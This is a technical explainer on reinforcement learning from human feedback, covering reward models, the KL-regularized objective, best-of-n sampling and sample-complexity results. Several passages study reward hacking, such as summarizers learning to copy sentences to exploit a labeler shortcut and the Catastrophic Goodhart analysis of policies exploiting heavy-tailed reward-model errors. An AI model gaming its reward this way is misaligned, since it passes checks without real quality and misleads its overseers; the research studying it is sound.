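# Reinforcement learning from human feedback with policy-gradient optimization

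## How the training loop works and where it came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgements of its output. People compare the model's responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way in 2022. It then used the same methods for ChatGPT, with slight differences in data collection, according to the company's announcement, which Lambert (2026) quotes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reinforcement learning algorithm has usually been a policy-gradient method, which samples responses from the model, scores them, and directly adjusts the model's parameters to favor the better responses.

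A language model produces text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a distribution over possible actions, so the language model being trained is called "the policy".

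### Why preferences become a score

A pretrained model predicts the next token of web text, which is a different task from following an instruction well. The obvious fix, training the model to imitate good answers written by people, has weaknesses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the training loss does not distinguish an invented fact from an odd choice of synonym, and that it rewards the model for reproducing poor demonstrations as well as good ones. Ideal answers also take a long time to write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), adds that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct response to imitate, but people can often tell which of two candidates is better.

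Reinforcement learning needs far too many samples for people to score each one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues put the requirement at hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead fitted a reward model to a small number of human choices and used it to score the samples. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a policy on about two million sampled continuations, using a reward model fitted to only 5,000 human choices.

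Both teams collected comparisons, although they needed a numerical reward. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On simulated robots, reward models fitted to comparisons also worked much better than ones fitted to the true scores, though on Atari games neither was consistently better. Comparisons are still noisy. When Ziegler and his co-authors each picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

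### The three stages

The standard pipeline comes from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token. The resulting SFT model follows instructions well enough for its samples to be worth comparing.

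Next comes the reward model. Labelers ranked alternative responses to each prompt in a set of about 33,000, and the team trained a model to predict which response they would prefer. A reward model is typically a language model whose last layer returns one number, $r(x,y)$, in place of next-token probabilities. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, is that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

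$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a labeler will prefer either one, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

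Reinforcement learning is the last stage, and it needs prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT) but no human labels. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, generates responses, and receives the reward model's scores. Ouyang and colleagues updated the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. A team can repeat the last two stages, collecting comparisons of the new policy's responses to retrain the reward model, although most of the InstructGPT comparisons used responses from supervised models.

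### One iteration

Up to four models take part in the reinforcement learning stage.

| Model | Job | Starts as | Does its training continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates the responses | SFT model | Yes |
| Reference policy | Supplies the probability each response had before reinforcement learning | Frozen copy of the SFT model | No |
| Reward model | Scores complete responses | SFT model with a new output layer | Usually not, until the next round of comparisons |
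| Critic | Predicts, from each partial response, the reward still to come | Copy of the reward model | Yes |

Stiennon and colleagues chose these starting points. They gave the critic its own parameters because, in a shared network, its updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. They also made the policy, reward model and critic the same size. PPO normally uses a critic, but several newer algorithms do without one, which leaves three models to hold in memory.

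An iteration then runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts. Ziegler and colleagues used 512 at a time for summarization and 1,024 for their style tasks.
2. Sample a response to each prompt from the policy. A response sampled during training is a rollout, and some algorithms take several per prompt.
3. Run the reward model on each finished response. It returns one number for the whole text and nothing for the individual tokens.
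4. Compute the log-probability of the same response under the policy and under the reference policy, and subtract a charge for the difference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the charge:
$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$
5. Subtract a baseline, meaning an estimate of the reward to expect on this prompt. What remains is the advantage.
6. Change the policy's parameters so that responses with positive advantage become more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. If there is a critic, train it to predict the observed rewards better.
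7. Discard the batch and return to step 1 with the changed policy.

For example, suppose a response scores 1.2, and its log-probability is −40 under the policy and −46 under the reference. The log ratio is 6, so with $\beta=0.05$ the penalty is 0.3 and $R$ is 0.9. If $R$ averages 0.5 across responses to this prompt, the advantage is 0.4 and the update makes the response more likely.

The log ratio in step 4, averaged over responses that the policy itself produces, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy:

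$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies' distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is averaged over samples from the first policy, so swapping the two gives a different quantity. For a single response, the log ratio can be negative, which turns the penalty into a small bonus.

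Stiennon and colleagues used this KL penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labelers judged only the style of a continuation.

### The policy gradient

The loop is trying to maximize the expected reward $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. Ordinary backpropagation cannot pass from the score back to the policy, because a random draw of discrete tokens lies between them. The way around this is an identity from calculus, $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which turns the gradient of an average into an average that sampling can estimate:

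$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely, and the reward determines how far to move in that direction. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so in this basic form every token's gradient is multiplied by the same reward, whether or not the token contributed to the score.

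In practice the advantage $A(x,y)=R(x,y)-b(x)$ takes the place of the reward. The baseline $b(x)$ drops out of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b(x)\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all responses sum to one whatever the parameters are, so a constant times $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's responses. Subtracting $b$ therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged, as long as $b$ does not depend on the particular response it is subtracted from. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), one of the algorithms without a critic, meets this condition by using the mean reward of the *other* responses to the same prompt as its baseline, which Lambert notes keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. The reward $R$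 in step 4 also contains $\pi_\theta$, but this only adds another constant times $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ to the gradient, so code can treat $R$ as a fixed number.

The baseline reduces noise in the updates. Suppose two equally likely responses to a prompt score 10 and 11. Without a baseline, the update raises the probability of whichever response is sampled by nearly the same amount, so the policy comes to favor the better one only after many samples. With a baseline of 10.5, a single sample of either response moves the policy in the right direction.

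The formulas assume that the responses were sampled from the current policy. Such data is called on-policy, while samples from an older version of the policy or from another model are off-policy. Generating text requires a lot of compute, so teams often take several gradient steps on one batch (Ziegler and colleagues took four), and the data is slightly off-policy from the second step on. To correct for this, they multiply each term by the importance ratio, which is the response's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Updates can become destructively large when this ratio is far from 1, so PPO clips it.

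### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. After 900 choices, collected in under an hour, a one-legged simulated robot could do repeated backflips, which are hard to specify in a hand-written reward function. In a test with simulated labels, the researchers trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of the run, and the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, which led to endless identical rallies. Later teams also had to deal with this failure.

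Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a KL penalty to keep the tuned model close to the original. With 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred its continuations to the untuned model's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred the results to human-written summaries, but not to the first three sentences of the text. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the policy had learned to exploit that shortcut, and the problem could not have been detected from a high preference rate among the same labelers.

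Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising labelers more closely. The labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size was preferred to the human-written ones in 43%. Part of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, and controlling for length cut their preference rate by about 5%.

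Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from summaries to instructions of every kind. Their labelers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Against GPT-3 of equal size, InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons. Scores on some public benchmarks fell during the reinforcement learning stage, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in updates on pretraining text. They also qualified the win rates, noting that training had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their 40 contractors and themselves.

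### Learned rewards in 2026

All four projects optimized a learned reward. Much reinforcement learning on language models now uses a verifiable reward instead, a score from a checker that determines whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. Lambert traces this change through published training recipes. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024, went through supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, preference tuning on about a million pairs, and then a small run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts.

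DeepSeek's R1 report of January 2025 described a method that made training on verifiable rewards the main stage. The experimental model R1-Zero learned only from rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. The developers left out a learned reward model because they found that it may suffer from reward hacking (high scores without the intended quality) at large scale, as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which standardizes rewards within a group of responses to the same prompt and so needs no critic. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) estimates that this roughly halves training memory and compute compared with PPO. But according to Lambert, the last reinforcement learning stage of the finished R1 combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with learned preference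 reward models for general use.

Several laboratories have since begun to train a specialist model for each domain, with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then distill the specialists into one student that learns from them on samples it generates itself. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash report first documented the procedure, and Lambert lists Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 among the models that followed. GLM-5 has three reinforcement learning stages before the distillation. Lambert's overview describes the stages of these recipes but not the reward or update rule used for each specialist, and the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. It is therefore hard to say how much of the reinforcement learning in the largest current systems relies on human preferences.

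The research literature distinguishes more clearly between the uses of verifiers and learned rewards. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes verifier-based rewards as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. For open-ended prompts, it points to learned reward models and to methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train on preference pairs without a reward model. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and Bilal (2026) describe the same split but see it as a problem. They argue that no program can check open-ended quality, and that a single learned score is a poor substitute because the policy will optimize whichever aspect of quality raises that score most.

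Settings that work with an exact-answer checker may not work with a learned reward model. Lambert observes that many reasoning projects have switched off the KL penalty. One of Stiennon and colleagues' two reasons for the penalty does not apply to an exact-answer checker, which is as reliable on unfamiliar text as on familiar text. That reason still applies to a learned reward model, so a successful run without the penalty on math problems is weak evidence that it is safe to drop when the reward is learned.

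## What the KL-regularized objective asks for

For one prompt $x$, the training loop maximizes the average reward after the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A few lines of algebra give a formula for the policy that maximizes this objective. Nobody can compute that policy for a real language model, but the formula shows what a perfect optimizer would produce, which helps separate faults in the objective from faults in the training.

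### The optimum in closed form

Write both terms as one sum over responses and take out a factor of $-\beta$:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The last denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

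$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Now replace the denominator by $Z\pi^*$:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, and the objective is lower by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ for any other policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the same formula from discrete choice theory, where it describes a decision maker who is penalized for departing from a default.

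Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 3, and the reference policy rarely produces C.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Optimum, $\beta=5$ | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Optimum, $\beta=1$ | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.37 |

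At $\beta=1$ the optimal policy still gives the worst response 29% of the time. A policy that always gave C would get a reward of 3, but its KL would be $\log(1/0.05)\approx3.00$, leaving a net value of almost zero. The untrained reference policy has a higher net value, 0.40.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

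The optimal policy depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ copied from another project is of little use unless the two reward models' scores have a similar spread. With a verifiable reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference policy is right 20% of the time, the optimum is right about 40% of the time at $\beta=1$ and more than 99.9% of the time at $\beta=0.1$. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies, so the mix of correct answers doesn't change.

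Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

The formula is hard to use directly because $Z$ sums over every possible response. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{510}$ different responses of 100 tokens. Policy-gradient training avoids the sum by sampling responses.

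### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood, meaning the probability of some observation given the response. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then at $\beta=1$ the likelihood is that probability, and $\pi^*$ is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. At $\beta=0.5$ the likelihood is squared, as if the same evidence had been observed twice. A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so this reading requires rewards of zero or below. If the reward has an upper limit, subtracting that limit meets this requirement without changing $\pi^*$.

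On this view, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a restricted family of distributions for the closest one. Here the family is the set of policies the network can represent, which may not include $\pi^*$. A run can therefore go wrong because $\pi^*$ is a bad target or because the policy ends up far from $\pi^*$. More training can bring the policy closer to $\pi^*$, but this makes the policy worse if $\pi^*$ is a bad target.

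Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that maximizing reward alone ruins the language model, while generative distributional control, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, minimizes a different divergence from the target and gets comparable results. This is a good argument about where the target comes from, but it doesn't help much with running the training loop. They concede that their view gives little guidance on hyperparameters and does not yet explain why Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward during training grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

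The closed form accounts for some of this. If rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, tilting by $e^{r/\beta}$ raises the mean reward by $s^2/\beta$ at a KL of $s^2/2\beta^2$, so the gain is $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. But this formula describes the optimal policies at different values of $\beta$, and a policy partway through training need not be one of them.

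### How close best-of-n sampling comes

Best-of-n sampling needs no policy training. It draws $n$ responses from the reference policy, scores them, and returns the one with the highest reward. This procedure defines a distribution over responses, so it has a KL divergence from the reference policy and is a natural baseline for policy-gradient training.

Earlier papers gave that divergence as exactly $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 1.84 for $n=16$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is only an upper bound. If a prompt has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2\approx0.69$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when the $n$ samples are almost certainly all different, as they are for most long answers, but too high when samples repeat, as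 they do for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

How close best-of-n comes to optimal depends on the measure of success. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, used the win rate against the reference policy and assumed that rewards vary continuously, so that ties never occur. Best-of-n then wins $n/(n+1)$ of comparisons, or 94% for $n=16$. The best possible policy at the same KL does less than one percentage point better, and the gap is widest at $n=2$. This optimal policy has the same exponential form as $\pi^*$, but replaces each reward with its percentile among the reference policy's responses.

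The loop described here maximizes average reward, and percentiles discard the size of the reward differences. In the three-response example, best-of-16 produces A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.003, 0.44 and 0.56, at a KL of 1.58. Setting $\beta$ to about 0.68 gives an optimum with the same KL. That optimum has a higher average reward than best-of-16 (2.28 compared with 2.12) but a lower win rate (87% compared with 91%, counting ties as half). Best-of-16 almost never returns A, the worst response, which helps its win rate, but it returns B more often than the optimum does.

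For average reward, the favorable results are asymptotic. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that best-of-n approaches the KL-constrained optimum as responses get longer, if each token is independent of the others and $n$ grows exponentially with length. Neither condition is realistic, although *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the comparison to models whose tokens depend on earlier ones. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) states that there is no general guarantee at a fixed $n$. Instead of always picking the highest-reward response, it picks one at random with more weight on higher rewards, and it proves that the resulting distribution's divergence from $\pi^*$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

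Best-of-n requires $n$ generations for every answer, which is why Gui and colleagues also train a model to imitate its output. Their experiments revealed a weakness in KL as a measure of drift. Response length varied a great deal between trained models, but the estimated KL did not reflect this, so users could notice changes in a model's behavior even when its estimated KL is low.

### How much data the objective needs

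The KL penalty also changes sample complexity, the number of scored responses a learner needs before its policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable value of the objective. Theorists usually study this in a contextual bandit, where the learner sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward. In RLHF, the context is the prompt, the action is the whole response and the reward is the response's score.

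Earlier analyses gave a sample complexity proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, with or without the KL penalty. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reduced it to $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ for small $\epsilon$. At that rate, cutting the shortfall $\epsilon$ to a tenth takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times.

The improvement comes from the smoothness of $\pi^*$. Without a penalty, a tiny error in the estimated rewards can change which response looks best, so the loss is proportional to the error. With the penalty, a small error moves $\pi^*$ only slightly, and the loss is at most $1/\beta$ times the average squared error. With $N$ samples, the squared error falls as $1/N$, while the error itself falls only as $1/\sqrt N$.

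A matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least as many samples as the smaller of $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ and $1/\epsilon^2$, up to constants and a term for the complexity of the reward class. So the fast rate applies only when $\epsilon$ is below $\beta$. For a run with $\beta=0.05$, it begins once the policy is within 0.05 reward points of the optimum. The theorem also measures distance to the *regularized* optimum, which is easy to reach when $\beta$ is large partly because it is close to the starting point.

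Zhao and colleagues' algorithm collects scores on the reference policy's responses, fits a reward function, computes the corresponding optimum, collects scores on that policy's responses, and refits on everything. The proof needs several assumptions that real language models violate:

- The true reward must belong to the class of functions the learner can fit. Human labelers disagree with one another, so a single true reward may not exist.
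- The learner must be able to compute $\pi^*$ exactly for any reward function. PPO only moves toward it, with noisy gradients and a limited budget.
- The reference policy's responses must reveal reward errors everywhere (the coverage condition). The measure of coverage is a worst case over every response with positive probability, and a language model gives every string of tokens some positive probability, including nonsense on which the reward model may be badly wrong.
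- Rewards must lie between 0 and some bound $B$. When the data are comparisons instead of scores, the sample requirement also contains a factor of $e^B$, which is about 22,000 for $B=10$.

The result is better evidence about the shape of the problem than a way to calculate how many comparisons to buy.

Later papers study regret, the total shortfall a learner accumulates over $T$ rounds, which usually grows as $\sqrt T$. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a rate of $\log T$ for algorithms that favor actions whose reward is still uncertain. It extends the result to problems with several steps, where the bound also depends on the number of steps. At a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $\log T$ is about 14, although the constants in front also matter. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies the simpler case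 of a fixed set of $K$ actions and no context. Under strong regularization, regret is between $\log T$ and $\log^2 T$, multiplied by $K/\beta$. When $\beta$ is small, regret returns to roughly $\sqrt{KT}$, the rate without any penalty.

In Zhao and colleagues' setting, the reference policy already covers the good responses, so the learner does not need to explore deliberately. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to online DPO by changing one line of code. XPO provably converges to a near-optimal policy under standard exploration conditions. It learns from preferences without a separate reward model, so the proof does not cover PPO with a learned reward.

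### When reward errors defeat the penalty

None of these results helps if the policy is maximizing the wrong reward. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus an error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found that whether keeping the KL small prevents the policy from exploiting the error depends on how often extreme errors occur. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.)

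A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. For example, an error might exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. If the policy shifts probability so that errors above 1,000 occur 0.5% of the time, the average score rises by at least 5 points, with a KL of about 0.07. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the same shift would require a KL of about 5. Under the heavy tail, shifting just 0.0005% of the probability to errors above a million also adds at least 5 points, and the KL falls to about 0.00014. For any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score, and if true quality is light-tailed, that policy may be no better than the reference.

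The closed form also fails for a heavy-tailed reward, because the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is infinite at every $\beta$, so $Z$ is infinite and the objective has no maximum. A bounded reward, such as the output of a pass-or-fail checker, prevents this, although the checker can still be wrong.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two learned reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion (Starling 7B-alpha). The scores of both looked consistent with light tails, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token strings also found none worth exploiting, since producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL of about 13 for a gain of about 0.02 points. The search did not cover the whole space, however, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also note that training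 may not find a bad low-KL policy even if one exists. They consider failure likely, though, if errors are heavy-tailed and a team caps the KL or adjusts $\beta$ to hold it at a target.

Lowering $\beta$ provably raises the optimum's true quality without limit if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. But the independence assumption fails. For example, a reward model could be exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for average ones. Its errors could be light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores would go mostly to average responses with large positive errors, so selecting for still higher scores would stop improving quality. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why experimenters see over-optimization even though reward models appear light-tailed. They conclude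 that the KL penalty alone cannot account for the success of RLHF.

One proposed remedy is to measure drift with a stricter divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, which *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) cites, advocates chi-squared preference optimization. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\Big)^2\Big].$$

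KL depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared depends on its square, so making a very rare response common becomes extremely expensive. In the heavy-tailed example, the shift to errors above 1,000 has a chi-squared divergence of about 25,000, and the shift to errors above a million raises it to about 25 million. The general guarantee follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For an error $X$,

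$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[X]\big|\le\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(X)}.$$

The policy can gain little from reward-model errors with finite variance if its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is small and the reward model is accurate on the reference policy's typical responses, which is where the reward model's training data usually come from. If a chi-squared penalty replaces the KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, and is zero for responses whose reward is below some cutoff.

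This bounds how much of the score can come from error, but it does not guarantee that true quality improves. Chi-squared is also harder to estimate in a policy-gradient loop. A response whose log ratio is 6 adds 6 to the sum used to estimate KL, but its probability ratio is about 403, so a few unusual samples can dominate the chi-squared estimate. The proposal is for direct alignment, which trains on preferences without this loop, so success there would not show that the penalty works with PPO and a learned reward.

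## Training the reward model and refreshing it

A penalty limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the reward model, but it does not remove the errors. Their size depends on how a team trains the reward model and whether the team retrains it as the policy changes.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

A scalar head is the output layer that turns the SFT model into a reward model. It is a single weight vector $\eta$, and the score is a dot product, $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$. The network computes a hidden state, an internal vector, for each token, and $\phi(x,y)$ is usually the one at the end-of-sequence token. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and the earlier ones, so only the last one reflects the entire response. In Llama 7B, each hidden state has 4,096 components, according to Liu, Shi and Sun. Fitting the head alone would be ordinary logistic regression, but teams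 normally train the whole network.

For a pair in which the labeler preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the Bradley–Terry loss is the negative log of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

| Score gap, preferred minus rejected | Predicted chance of the labeler's choice | Loss | Slope of the loss (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
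| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slope of the loss is largest for pairs that the model ranks wrongly, so those pairs change the parameters most. The slope never reaches zero, so repeated passes over the same pairs keep widening the gaps between their scores and can make the model overconfident. Teams have therefore usually trained for one epoch, a single pass over the data. But in *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models under varied settings, and eight of their 18 best were trained for two epochs. The starting model also mattered. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct judged mathematics better than ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

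Some newer reward models are generative. They write a judgement of two responses and then name the better one, which takes more compute. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge that averaged 76.8% accuracy on three benchmarks when it gave a one-token verdict and 82.9% when it always wrote a reflection first. It averaged 81.1% when it reflected only on comparisons where its first verdict was uncertain.

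### What accuracy leaves out

A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. The order is enough for best-of-n sampling, since a perfect ranking always puts the best sample first. A policy gradient also depends on the gaps. If the responses that the policy usually produces score 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, their advantages are close to zero and the policy barely changes, even if the ranking is right.

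Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, made this precise. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt, and they prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance of the initial policy}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the higher derivatives shrink with it, so the gradient cannot grow quickly during training. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Razin and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. Training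 the same kind of policy with a very inaccurate reward model can be fast if the model scores one good response much higher than all the others.

Their experiments used sampled gradients (RLOO) and learned rewards. The researchers took a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and used it to relabel the preference data. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, sampled from the initial 2.8-billion-parameter policy, and off-policy pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They built a sixth by compressing the ground truth's scores without changing their order.

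| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

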